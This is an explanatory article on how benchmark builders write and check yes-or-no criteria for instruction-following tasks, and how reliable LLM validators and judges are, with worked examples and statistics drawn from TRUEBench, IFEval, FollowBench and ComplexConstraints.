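# LLM validators for benchmark constraints, and the reliability of model-based evaluation criteria

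## What are benchmark constraints, and what can be wrong with them?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. For a sum or a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the model's output with an answer key. Most tasks people give an assistant at work have no answer key. For example, many different summaries of the same meeting may all be good. Benchmark builders therefore list what any acceptable answer to each task must do, and score each answer against that list.

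Each benchmark task has an instruction, which a model answers, and a checklist for judging the answer. A constraint is a requirement that the answer must meet, and a criterion is the yes-or-no test for one constraint. The checklist contains all the criteria for the task. Some builders attach points or weights to the criteria, which makes the checklist a rubric. People who write checklists make mistakes, and since 2025 some builders have used a second language model to look for those mistakes before the benchmark goes into use.

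### Explicit and implicit constraints

An explicit constraint is stated in the instruction, such as "within 1,200 characters" or "only output the translated text". An implicit constraint is unstated but follows from what the user evidently wants. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) is meant to capture both kinds. Samsung Research built the benchmark, which has 1,329 tasks in 12 languages, to test models as office assistants.

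In one of their tasks, a user asks for an abbreviation of a service's description, "Service-agnostic Pipeline for Engineering, Collecting, Training, and Retrieving Everything". Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, proposed "Universal Pipeline for ECTRE". The checklist has three criteria: the answer must shorten the phrase, every letter in the answer must occur in the original, and the language must stay the same. The proposal fails the second criterion because the original phrase contains no letter u. The user didn't state this requirement, but the word "abbreviation" implies it. The criterion is still only an approximation, since a scramble of letters from the phrase would also meet it.

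### From code to judges

IFEval, one of the most cited benchmarks of instruction following, uses code to check responses. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built its 541 prompts from 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, including word counts, forbidden words, a set number of bullet points and the absence of commas. They chose code because human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a model used as a grader may be wrong.

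Code also makes errors. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and a plain string match then fails a compliant answer because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, "loose" score. Their program removes formatting marks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and accepts the answer if any of the eight resulting versions passes. This can pass answers that should fail, because cutting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

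The more serious problem is validity, or whether the test measures what its builders claim. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, point out that a model can produce nonsense and still pass IFEval if it avoids commas and the letter "c". Parts of the test also became too easy. By September 2024, *Eureka* (2024) showed the stronger models approaching 100% in some IFEval categories. Researchers still use the test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on both IFEval and IFBench, a 2025 successor with 58 types of constraint, and uses a model's judgment for instructions that code cannot check.

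That last step goes back to *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 820 instructions, nearly half of them open-ended. No program can decide, for example, whether an explanation of how the US states got their names is in the style of Shakespeare with a touch of humour. *FollowBench* used code to check answers to the closed questions and GPT-4 as a judge for the rest, to decide whether each answer met each criterion. GPT-4 was also shown how the instruction had grown, one constraint at a time. On 100 sampled cases, its verdicts matched the majority vote of three human experts 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 79% without the history of the instruction, and to 67% when the judge gave one overall mark out of ten, with anything above five as a pass. The experts agreed with one another in 85% of cases, but with 100 cases a gap of three points is well within sampling error, so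 it does not show that the judge was better than the experts.

In FollowBench, the judge still had to identify the constraints itself. For *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts do this in advance by splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. For a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five of them positive, the questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long, and whether five are positive. But the questions can still be vague. Another task asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its criteria is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people have trouble agreeing on what "helpful" means.

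*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) directly compares code with a model judge on its benchmark, ComplexBench. Code could settle only 17% of the criteria in the test sample. On those, code agreed with human verdicts 95.4% of the time, after a model had picked out the relevant part of the answer, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4 alone. On the remaining, open-ended criteria, GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts 86.3% of the time. Using a model judge thus made it possible to evaluate the greater part of real instructions, but the judge, a model from late 2023, gave a wrong verdict on roughly one in seven of these open-ended criteria.

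Criteria scored by a judge made implicit constraints testable, but someone still had to write those constraints down. Park and colleagues give an example from FollowBench, in which the instruction asks for a passage to be translated into Chinese. It explicitly requires that the output contain only the translation and that numbers also be in Chinese. An answer that leaves out the second of the passage's two sentences meets both requirements. It fails only if the checklist also forbids additions, omissions and changes of meaning. A later benchmark by Mehta and colleagues takes up this distinction by labelling every criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective.

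### Who plays which role

A model can have one of four roles in this process. A criteria writer turns an instruction into a checklist. In *XIFBench* (2025), for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts the yes-or-no questions, and two human annotators check a sample of 10% of the instructions. A validator reads a task and its checklist and reports defects, but doesn't grade any answers. A judge applies the criteria to the answers. The evaluated model produces the answers that the benchmark scores.

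The validator is the newest of these roles, though it has a forerunner in IFEval. Zhou and colleagues combined constraints at random, which could produce a prompt that demanded both five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words, so they prompted a language model to find illogical combinations to remove. Park and colleagues added a model that inspects the finished checklist, after which human annotators fix the problems it finds.

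One model may hold several roles at once, as the following cases show.

| Benchmark | Criteria writer | Validator | Judge | Evaluated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, by Jiang and colleagues | the judge identifies the constraints itself | none | code and GPT-4 | 13, including the judge |
| ComplexBench, by Wen and colleagues | people | none | code and GPT-4 | 15, including the judge |
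| WildIFEval, by Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WildIFEval* | GPT-4o | none | DeepSeek-V3 | 14, including the judge |
| TRUEBench, by Park and colleagues | people | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | 31, including the validator but not the judge |

WildIFEval uses real requests to chatbots. DeepSeek-V3 judged all 14 models, including itself, and came first, although Lior and colleagues report that three other judges also put it first on a sample of 500 tasks. Park and colleagues excluded o3 from their ranking because it was the judge, but they included DeepSeek-R1 even though it had helped shape the checklists used to score the models.

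### All or nothing

A checklist yields a verdict on each criterion, and the builder must still turn the verdicts into a score. TRUEBench uses an all-or-nothing rule. Write dᵢ = 1 if the answer meets criterion i and dᵢ = 0 if it does not. For a checklist of n criteria the result is

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ,

so a single zero makes the whole answer fail. In a conversation of several turns, every turn must pass. The benchmark's headline figure, the pass rate, is the average of D over all tasks. The alternative is partial credit, the share of criteria met, which Qin and colleagues use. The choice matters most for long checklists. Lior and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing score falls as the number of constraints in a task rises, while the share of constraints met stays level.

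Park and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that one broken requirement can make a piece of work unusable. They add that the rule brings their ranking of models closer to those of three other benchmarks. For example, the rank correlation with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, is 0.91 under the strict rule and 0.78 with partial credit by criterion. The usability argument is better, because agreement with a science test is weak evidence of how to score office work. The strict rule makes the result depend heavily on the quality of each criterion.

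### Three defects and what they do to a score

Park and colleagues want a checklist to be correct (free of errors and contradictions), minimal (with nothing superfluous), and sufficient (with nothing missing). The abbreviation task shows what happens when each property is missing. Suppose 100 models answer it and 60 of the answers deserve to pass.

- Someone adds a wrong criterion, that the short form must contain the letter u. This contradicts the rule that every letter must come from the original phrase, so no answer can satisfy both, and the number of passes drops from 60 to 0.
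- Someone adds a superfluous criterion, that the answer must explain what each letter stands for. If 45 of the 60 good answers happen to do so, 45 pass.
- Someone leaves out the criterion about letters. If 20 answers broke that rule and no other, they now pass as well, and the total rises to 80.

Partial credit reduces the effect of the first two defects. With four criteria, a good answer that fails only the defective one scores 0.75 instead of 0. Partial credit doesn't help with the third defect, because an answer that breaks an unwritten requirement gets full marks under either scoring rule.

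Under the all-or-nothing rule, an extra criterion can never raise the pass rate, and a missing one can never lower it. A wrong criterion may do either, because an incorrect answer key fails right answers and passes wrong ones. These errors may cancel out across a benchmark, so a plausible average doesn't prove that the checklists are sound. The ranking can still be distorted, since an unnecessary demand for explanations favours verbose models. One bad checklist among 1,329 moves the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but if a tenth of the checklists contain contradictions, no model can score above 90%.

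Longer checklists are more likely to contain defects. Mehta and colleagues' tasks have between 10 and 40 criteria each, with a median of 19. If each criterion had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of 19-criterion checklists would contain at least one wrong criterion. The best model in their June 2026 table met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. That figure reflects the model's failures, any faults in the checklists, and the judge's errors, which also accumulate with checklist length.

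Published examples can have such faults too. Park and colleagues print a task to write a report on training for climbers, within 1,200 characters and based on recent research or case studies. One criterion requires "approximately" 1,200 characters, which is looser than the instruction, so a report of 1,250 characters would break the instruction but might well pass. Another requires the answer to meet the stated conditions, which repeats the criteria on length and sources. The judge marked this criterion as met, although the answer ran to 2,671 characters, which is too long under either wording. The printed version may be a shortened translation.

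### Measuring whether a validator or a judge is right

A validator's reports need checking too. Take 100 checklists, 50 of them defective, and a validator that flags 40, of which 30 really are defective. The other 10 flags are false alarms, and 20 defective checklists go unnoticed. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30/40 = 0.75. Recall is the share of defective checklists that the validator finds, 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

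F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

An F1 score means little unless the reader knows what share of the checklists is defective. If 50 of 100 checklists were defective, a validator that flagged all of them without reading them would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. If only 10 were defective, the same validator's F1 would be 0.18. F1 also doesn't show whether false alarms or missed defects are more common, and the two have different consequences. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, whereas a missed defect stays in the benchmark unless a person catches it.

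For judges, the usual question is how far their verdicts match those of people. Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers pass, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p as the observed agreement and e as the agreement that chance alone would produce,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose a judge and a human each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80% of their verdicts. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement e is 0.68 and κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. If each had passed only 50, the same 80% agreement would give κ = 0.60. On the scale that Park and colleagues use, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. They report their judge's agreement with people as a kappa, but FollowBench and ComplexBench report raw percentage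 agreement, so the larger numbers from these older benchmarks do not show that their judges were more reliable.

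## How does an LLM validator help to refine constraints?

In TRUEBench, annotators first revised each checklist after seeing how four models answered the task and how a judge graded those answers. The validator, DeepSeek-R1, then inspected the revised checklist. Reading a checklist reveals different defects than testing it on answers does.

### Drafting the tasks and checklists

Park and colleagues had 44 in-house annotators write about 30 to 40 tasks each. For each task, the annotators imagined using an assistant at work and wrote a specific request, with several constraints where the task allowed. They saw examples of constraints but, unlike in IFEval, did not have to pick from a fixed list of types. Park and colleagues expected realistic requests to come with unstated requirements.

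Six annotators then checked that each prompt belonged to office work, matched the task description, and made a clear request. If any of them objected, the prompt went back for revision until all six agreed. This left 1,329 prompts. The annotators broke each one down into requirements and wrote the criteria. Each criterion had to be pass-or-fail and contain only one condition, so that a failure would show which requirement the answer had broken.

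### Revising criteria after seeing answers

Four models then answered every prompt: o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3, the benchmark's judge, graded more than 5,000 answers against the draft checklists. The annotators read the answers together with o3's verdicts and revised a checklist wherever they disagreed with a verdict. They had three rules:

- If o3 passed a bad answer because a criterion was unclear, they made the criterion clearer.
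- If o3 passed a bad answer because a criterion was missing, they added it. Implicit constraints that nobody had thought of could enter the checklist here.
- If o3 failed a good answer because a criterion was too strict, they relaxed or removed it.

The second rule would fix the checklist for FollowBench's translation task. An annotator who reads the answer with the missing sentence will notice the gap and add a criterion against omissions, because such a mistake is much easier to recognise than to foresee.

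The rules don't cover cases where the criterion is sound but o3 applies it wrongly. If o3 miscounted a 1,190-character report and failed it against a 1,200-character limit, then under the third rule, the annotator would have to loosen a correct limit. A sensible annotator might leave it alone, but the stated aim was to make the two verdicts agree. Revising in this way fits the checklist to one judge, and a different judge may read the same words differently. The annotators also saw o3's verdicts while forming their own, which may have biased them towards o3. Where an annotator and o3 both overlooked the same flaw, there was no disagreement to prompt a revision.

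### What the validator reads and returns

Park and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction and its revised checklist, but no answers. Their prompt tells it to act as a "meta-reviewer" and decide whether another model could use the checklist to grade an answer properly. It checks for three categories of error, one for each property the researchers want a checklist to have.

| Property | Defect to report | Example of a defect | Example that is not a defect |
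|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A criterion contradicts the instruction or another criterion | The instruction asks for a translation into Korean, and the criterion checks for English | The instruction asks for the same number of sentences as the original, and the criterion checks this |
| Minimality | A criterion demands something the instruction doesn't call for | The criterion demands bullet points in a simple summary | The criterion demands correct grammar or no invented facts |
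| Sufficiency | No criterion covers a condition stated in the instruction | The instruction asks for a three-line summary, and no criterion checks the number of lines | The criterion requires the "key elements" of a conversation without naming them |

The validator returns a written reason for its verdict, a plan for improving the task or checklist, and a short record that lists the categories of error and gives the whole checklist a PASS or FAIL. One error is enough for a FAIL. For example, one criterion in the abbreviation task mistakenly requires the short form to contain the letter u. A good report would classify this as a correctness error, explain that the original phrase has no u, and propose deleting the criterion. The record has no field for the faulty criterion, so the annotator has to identify it from the written reason.

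Park and colleagues devote much of the prompt to preventing false alarms. The validator must treat the criteria as minimum conditions, not as a description of the ideal answer, and report only errors serious enough to confuse the judge. It must also assume that the judge has an excellent command of language and knows enough to answer the instruction itself. A criterion may therefore ask for "the differences" between a quantum computer and a classical one without listing them. A criterion that begins with "if" applies only to answers that meet the condition, so it doesn't count as an extra demand.

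These instructions save reviewers' time, but they also keep the validator from reporting some real defects. Park and colleagues count wrong answer keys in reasoning tasks as correctness defects, but in the prompt they instruct the validator to accept every fact in the criteria, even one that conflicts with its own knowledge. This precaution makes sense if the annotators' knowledge of the material is better than the model's. However, a validator that follows it will not report a wrong key unless the key also contradicts something else in the task.

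The prompt's error category for sufficiency is also narrower than the paper's definition, which includes implicit requirements. The category covers only conditions "explicitly stated in the instruction". The validator may still report a missing implicit constraint, because the prompt also includes the broader question of whether the checklist has all the necessary conditions. Read literally, though, the category would let the abbreviation checklist pass without its criterion about letters, because the user never stated that requirement. Finding implicit constraints therefore depends mainly on the annotators and on the revision against answers.

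The validator also has to ignore duplicate criteria, though they can affect scores. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a repeated criterion would make no difference if the judge were always right, but it gives a fallible judge a second chance to fail a good answer by mistake. If the judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a second copy raises the chance of failing a good answer to 9.75%. Under partial credit, the repeated requirement counts double. The redundant criterion in the climbing report's checklist is consistent with the validator's instruction to ignore duplicates.

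After each pass, the annotators corrected the defects, mostly by changing criteria, but they could rewrite the prompt if its ambiguity had caused the problem. They also used the flagged tasks as a guide when they rechecked the others, so one good flag could lead to corrections in checklists that the validator had passed. The validator and the annotators then repeated the review until people found no more defects.

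Letting people make the final decisions was wise, since o3 reached an F1 score of only 0.61 when Park and colleagues tested it in the validator's role. But they don't report how many rounds the loop took, how many flags the annotators rejected, or how much the revisions changed the models' scores, so we don't know how much the validator contributed to the finished benchmark.

### A calibration loop with a flip test

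Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data of this kind. For ComplexConstraints, released in June 2026, they had a model apply a criterion to an answer for which the author had already decided the correct verdict, rather than review the criterion's wording.

The work starts before there are any criteria. The author reads several models' answers to the prompt and restates in their own words what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues give the case of a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A checklist that took the request at face value would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The author then drafts the criteria against a reference answer and takes each criterion through a loop:

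1. The author grades the reference answer by hand.
2. A model in the judge's role, which Mehta and colleagues call the verifier, grades the same answer.
3. If the verdicts differ, the author considers whether the wording is ambiguous and, if so, rewrites it.
4. The author edits the answer so that the correct verdict is now the opposite one, and checks that the verifier's verdict flips as well.

A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

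One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The verifier flagged the words "his heart". Both begin with h, which meets a crude definition of alliteration, but few readers would hear it as alliteration because "his" is normally unstressed. The author rewrote the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. The phrase is acceptable under this wording because only "heart" counts. For the flip test, the author might change the phrase to "heavy heart", which has two stressed words beginning with h, and the verifier should then fail the poem. Mehta and colleagues report that the verifier agreed with the author on both the original and the edited poem, although they don't print the edited version.

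The flip test matters because a verifier that passes everything will match the author's verdicts on every good answer, so only an answer that should fail can reveal the problem. But two verdicts per criterion are not many. If the verifier misapplies a criterion to one answer in ten, and its errors are independent, it will still get both test answers right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the criterion will go through unchanged. The loop is therefore good at finding wording that regularly misleads the judge, but much weaker at finding wording that misleads it only occasionally.

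A validator with TRUEBench's prompt would probably have accepted "avoid alliteration", because it must assume that the judge can handle slight ambiguity. The calibration loop tests that assumption. It also led Mehta and colleagues to some general rules, such as splitting criteria that are too broad to grade reliably and writing the correct answer into factual criteria so that the judge need not rely on memory. Park and colleagues allow criteria that omit the answer, such as the one on quantum computers. This leaves room for correct answers that the criterion's author did not think of, but it makes the verdict depend on the judge's own knowledge. Including the answer reduces that dependence, but a mistake in it will affect every verdict on that criterion.

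Since the loop compares the verifier with the author, it cannot correct an author who has misunderstood the task. Surge AI gives an example in its post on the dataset. A user asks for the last three characters of each filename to extract the file extensions. An author might write a criterion that requires exactly the last three characters. The verifier would agree with the author about every answer, and its verdict would change whenever it should. But for photo.jpeg, the criterion requires "peg", which is useless to the user. The earlier step, in which the author works out what the user is trying to do, protects against this kind of mistake.

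Mehta and colleagues do not measure what the loop adds. They give no agreement rates from before and after calibration, no count of rewritten criteria, and no comparison with criteria that skipped the loop. They report that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their tasks and criteria raised the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%, but that gain comes from a single training run and reflects the combined effect of the prompts, the experts' work and the calibration. In their conclusion, they leave open which design decisions account for the improvement on other benchmarks. Surge AI's post also describes the loop but adds no figures on it. The missing comparison is a weakness because the company has a commercial interest in showing that carefully calibrated criteria are worth paying for.

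It is also unclear how well the calibration carries over from one model to another. Mehta and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge during training, but they don't name the verifier they used in the loop. Defining alliteration in terms of stress should help any competent judge, but other rewordings may suit only the model that prompted them.

### Reading a checklist and running it

The abbreviation task allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. As before, suppose that 60 of 100 answers deserve to pass, and consider one defect at a time. If a share q of all answers would receive a wrong verdict because of the defect, the chance that at least one of four random answers reveals it is

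1 − (1 − q)⁴.

| Defect | Share of answers that reveal it (q) | Chance that one of four answers does | Does TRUEBench's prompt cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion demands the letter u | 60% | 97% | yes, under correctness |
| A criterion demands an explanation of each letter | 15% | 48% | yes, under minimality |
| The criterion about letters is missing | 20% | 59% | not clearly, because the constraint is implicit |

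An annotator who reads four answers will almost always find the contradiction, because it makes every good answer fail. The annotator will miss the superfluous demand for an explanation about half the time, because most good answers happen to include one. A validator can catch that demand without any answers, by checking that the user never asked for an explanation. The answers are more helpful for finding the missing criterion, since the annotator only has to notice that "Universal" begins with a letter that isn't in the original phrase.

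These percentages assume that annotators spot every wrong verdict and that the four answers are independent. Both assumptions are optimistic. Two of the four models are from OpenAI and two are from DeepSeek, and models from the same developer may well make similar mistakes. Four answers are also too few to reveal rare defects reliably. If only one answer in 20 reveals a defect, the chance of seeing it in four answers is 19%.

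Some defects appear only when a judge applies the checklist. The main one is ambiguous wording, as with the poem. Applying the checklist can also reveal a wrong answer key, if a model gives the right answer and the annotator recognises it as right. When the judge's verdict is wrong, the annotator must still work out whether the criterion or the judge is at fault.

Having the validator read the criteria is especially useful after a round of revisions, because each criterion that an annotator adds in response to a bad answer may contradict an older one or ask for too much. The validator reads the whole checklist without the answer that prompted the change, so it is well placed to detect these problems. That is a good reason for TRUEBench's order, in which annotators try the criteria on answers before the validator checks them. However, in the procedure Park and colleagues describe, only the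 validator's check and the human revision repeat. They mention no further trial on answers, so an ambiguity introduced in the last round of edits could have remained.

Mehta and colleagues' loop has the opposite problem. It tests criteria one at a time, and they describe no separate check for contradictions between criteria. The author may still find a contradiction by noticing that the reference answer cannot meet both criteria, or the second expert may catch it.

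### Doing without a person

Builders of training data have automated both kinds of check. They need many thousands of instructions and can discard doubtful ones, whereas a benchmark builder usually wants to repair a task that took an expert hours to write.

*Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) presents AutoIF, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team for instructions that code can check. People write a small set of seed instructions, and a language model produces variations on them. For each instruction, the model writes several checking programs and several test cases. AutoIF keeps a program only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the programs handle it correctly. It drops any instruction left with no programs or no test cases.

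If an instruction is to keep a response under 20 characters, "Yes." should pass and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." should fail. A program that mistakenly counted words would pass both, and a correct test case would reveal the error. But the same model writes the programs and the test cases. If it misunderstands the instruction in most of them, the wrong ones will agree with each other and the correct ones will be discarded. The threshold for keeping a program is also lenient, since a program that is right on only three of five test cases is kept.

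Dong and colleagues therefore add a second check. The model translates each program back into an instruction, and a classifier compares the result with the original. If the two contradict each other, the researchers discard the instruction. The model would translate the faulty program back as "under 20 words", so the classifier could detect the difference. A last filter targets constraints that make no sense for a given request, such as a two-word limit on a news article. The model scores how well the request, the constraint and the answer fit together on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers discard anything below 8.

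*Fine-Grained Constraint Generation-Verification for Improved Instruction-Following* (Liang, Hou and Wang, 2025) presents FiGV, a method that comes closer to TRUEBench's validator. A model adds constraints to a simple request, then runs a "legality check" on whether the new instruction is complete, free of conflicts, and gives enough context for an answer. In the paper's example, the model adds four constraints to a request for advice on improving one's coding skills: a limit of 50 words, a formal tone, an example at the end, and ten bullet points. It then flags ten points as incompatible with 50 words and removes the bullet-point constraint.

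That verdict may be wrong. Ten points of three words each take up 30 words and leave 20 for the example. The result would be terse but would meet every constraint. With no person to review the flag, a difficult but possible combination disappears from the data.

Liang and colleagues also test each instruction by having the model write several answers and scoring how well each one meets the constraints. For constraints that code can check, such as length, the score averages the model's judgment with the result from a program that has passed AutoIF's cross-check. For other constraints, the score uses only the model's judgment. If even the best answer scores below a threshold, they discard the instruction because its constraints may conflict. This is a sensible way to detect contradictions, but it cannot distinguish an impossible instruction from one that is too hard for the model. Filtering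 a training set this way loses some difficult examples, but filtering a benchmark this way would remove the tasks that separate strong models from weak ones.

### Criteria drift

In both TRUEBench and ComplexConstraints, people look at models' answers before they settle the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) offers evidence that they need to. It presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on the output of their own applications. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and a model writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks. Much like TRUEBench's three rules, this favors checks that fail the bad outputs and pass the good ones.

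Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use the tool on a task adapted from a real application. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. Even those who graded some outputs first refined their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a participant had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

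A study of nine people doing one task is weak evidence for such a general claim. The participants were also developing checks for a single application, where the developer's preferences decide what counts as good, rather than for a public test. But the finding fits the examples from TRUEBench. Few people would think to forbid foreign letters in an abbreviation before seeing a model use them. If criteria drift is common, a checklist written without looking at any answers is likely to be incomplete, and a validator that reads only the instruction and the checklist has the same limitation.

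Drift also affects the human verdicts that serve as the standard. An annotator who has graded 40 tasks may be stricter or more lenient than at the start, so the first checklists may need another look. TRUEBench's annotators went back over their tasks, using the validator's flags as a guide.

The main objection to revising criteria in this way is that they may fit only the answers the annotators saw. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people drew general conclusions from a single failure or a handful of outputs. For example, if one model hides its abbreviation in a long explanation, the annotator may add a criterion that forbids explanations, and another model may then fail for including a short, helpful one. The criteria are just as likely to miss errors that none of the four models made but that a weaker or later model might make. The four models that supplied the answers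 also appear in TRUEBench's ranking, so any such fit could affect their scores.

A validator can offset part of this, because its minimality check should catch unnecessary demands such as a ban on explanations. It helps less with errors that nobody has seen yet. A more direct test would revise the criteria using some models' answers and then compare the judge with human graders on other models' answers, just as machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data. Park and colleagues come close to this in their study of agreement between o3 and people, where four of the five models had supplied no answers for the revision. But the study covers only 30 tasks and does not compare the original checklists with the revised ones.

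## How often is the validator right about a checklist?

Park and colleagues tested a validator once, using o3 instead of DeepSeek-R1 to avoid favouring R1, whose reports had already shaped the checklists. They compared each checklist's criteria before and after the human revision. If the annotators had changed the criteria, the right verdict was FAIL, and otherwise it was PASS. They ran o3 with eight versions of the validator's prompt, one for each combination of the three properties, and calculated an F1 score for each, presumably counting FAIL as the verdict to detect.

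| Properties named in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.333 |
| correctness | 0.181 |
| minimality | 0.364 |
| sufficiency | 0.502 |
| correctness and minimality | 0.328 |
| correctness and sufficiency | 0.548 |
| minimality and sufficiency | 0.598 |
| all three | 0.610 |

Adding sufficiency to a prompt raises the score the most, by 0.17 to 0.37 depending on what else the prompt contains. Adding minimality raises it by 0.03 to 0.15. Adding correctness lowers the score in two of the four comparisons and never raises it by more than 0.05.

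### Why correctness added so little

Park and colleagues suggest that the annotators' checklists had few correctness errors to begin with but often lacked implicit constraints. A validator that looks only for contradictions will miss every checklist that people changed for another reason. The low F1 of 0.181 that o3 scored under the correctness prompt is consistent with this. If at least half of o3's flags were right, it found only 10% or 11% of the changed checklists.

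This would also explain why o3 did worse with that prompt than with the one that named no properties, where it could report any defect it noticed. The full prompt also opens by asking whether the criteria are "sufficient and appropriate". If that sentence stayed in all eight versions, even the prompt that named no properties included a cue to look for missing requirements.

But the test may have missed some correctness errors. Because the prompt requires the validator to accept every fact in the criteria, neither R1 nor o3 would normally report a wrong answer key, and an uncorrected key counts as sound in the test. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to record what kind of defect each change repaired and compare o3's correctness flags with the correctness repairs alone.

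The last step in the table, from 0.598 to 0.610, is too small to interpret because Park and colleagues don't report the number of checklists in the test or a margin of error. If there were 100 checklists, and people changed 40 and o3 flagged 40, replacing one false alarm with one correct flag would raise F1 by 0.025.

### What an F1 of 0.61 can hide

If p is the share of checklists that are defective, a validator that flags all of them without reading any scores

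F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

This equals 0.610 when p is about 0.44. If people changed more than 44% of the checklists, o3 scored below a validator that does nothing but write FAIL. Park and colleagues don't report p, precision or recall, so the comparison is impossible. Three very different validators could have produced their result on 100 checklists:

| Defective checklists | Flags | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed defects | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
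|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 44 | 100 | 44 | 56 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 32 | 28 | 4 | 32 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

If 20 of the 100 checklists are defective, the validator saves people from reading 61 checklists and misses only two defects. If 44 are defective, it is useless. If 60 are defective, it scores below the trivial baseline, but it would still be worth having if somebody also read the checklists it passes, because seven out of eight of its flags are right.

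It isn't clear which case is closest to TRUEBench. Park and colleagues write that their "initial human-annotated constraints" generally met the correctness condition, which suggests that they compared the annotators' first drafts with the final versions. If so, p could be high, because it would include every revision that o3's verdicts prompted. If the comparison started from the version that R1 read, p could be much lower.

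Plain accuracy can also mislead when rubrics are tested on answers. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a generated rubric with a balanced accuracy of 52%, which is about chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and on flawed answers. On a test set where more than 80% of the answers were flawed, the rubric still had higher plain accuracy than a hand-written one because it failed nearly every answer. The paper therefore reports the success rates on good and flawed answers separately.

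Whatever the value of p, either precision or recall was 0.61 or lower, because F1 always lies between them. Measured against the annotators' changes, o3 either missed at least 39% of the defective checklists or was wrong in at least 39% of its flags. Park and colleagues call the F1 score "suboptimal" and conclude that the final human revision remains critical.

### "Changed by a person" as a label

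The score also depends on whether an annotator's change is a good sign of a defect, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

The annotators had R1's reports when they made the last round of changes. They were more likely to notice a defect that R1 had described than one it had missed, although they also rechecked the remaining checklists. If o3 found a defect that both R1 and the annotators had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm. Part of the score may therefore measure agreement between two models following nearly the same instructions. If the earlier revisions count as well, o3 was also predicting changes that its own verdicts as a judge had prompted.

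Annotators may change a criterion that wasn't wrong. For example, an annotator may have replaced "shortened form" with "abbreviation" in the checklist for the abbreviation task because it reads better, and the test would then count FAIL as the correct verdict. Conversely, if annotators fixed an ambiguous task by rewriting only the prompt, a validator that had correctly spotted the ambiguity would get no credit.

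The label also doesn't show whether the validator found the right defect. Suppose the abbreviation checklist is missing the criterion about letters, but o3 flags it on the grounds that the criterion about language is superfluous. If an annotator later adds the missing criterion, the test counts o3's flag as correct, even though removing the language criterion would have made the checklist worse. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tests models on whole benchmarks, separates findings that identify the same root cause as an expert's revision from those that only point to the right area.

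Procedures used for later benchmarks would yield better labels. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flags criteria for problems such as ambiguity or combining several requirements. An expert then modifies, splits, merges or deletes each flagged criterion, or keeps it if the flag was a false positive. These decisions are enough to calculate the model's precision, which is the share of flags that led to an edit, but not its recall, because the experts examine only the flagged criteria.

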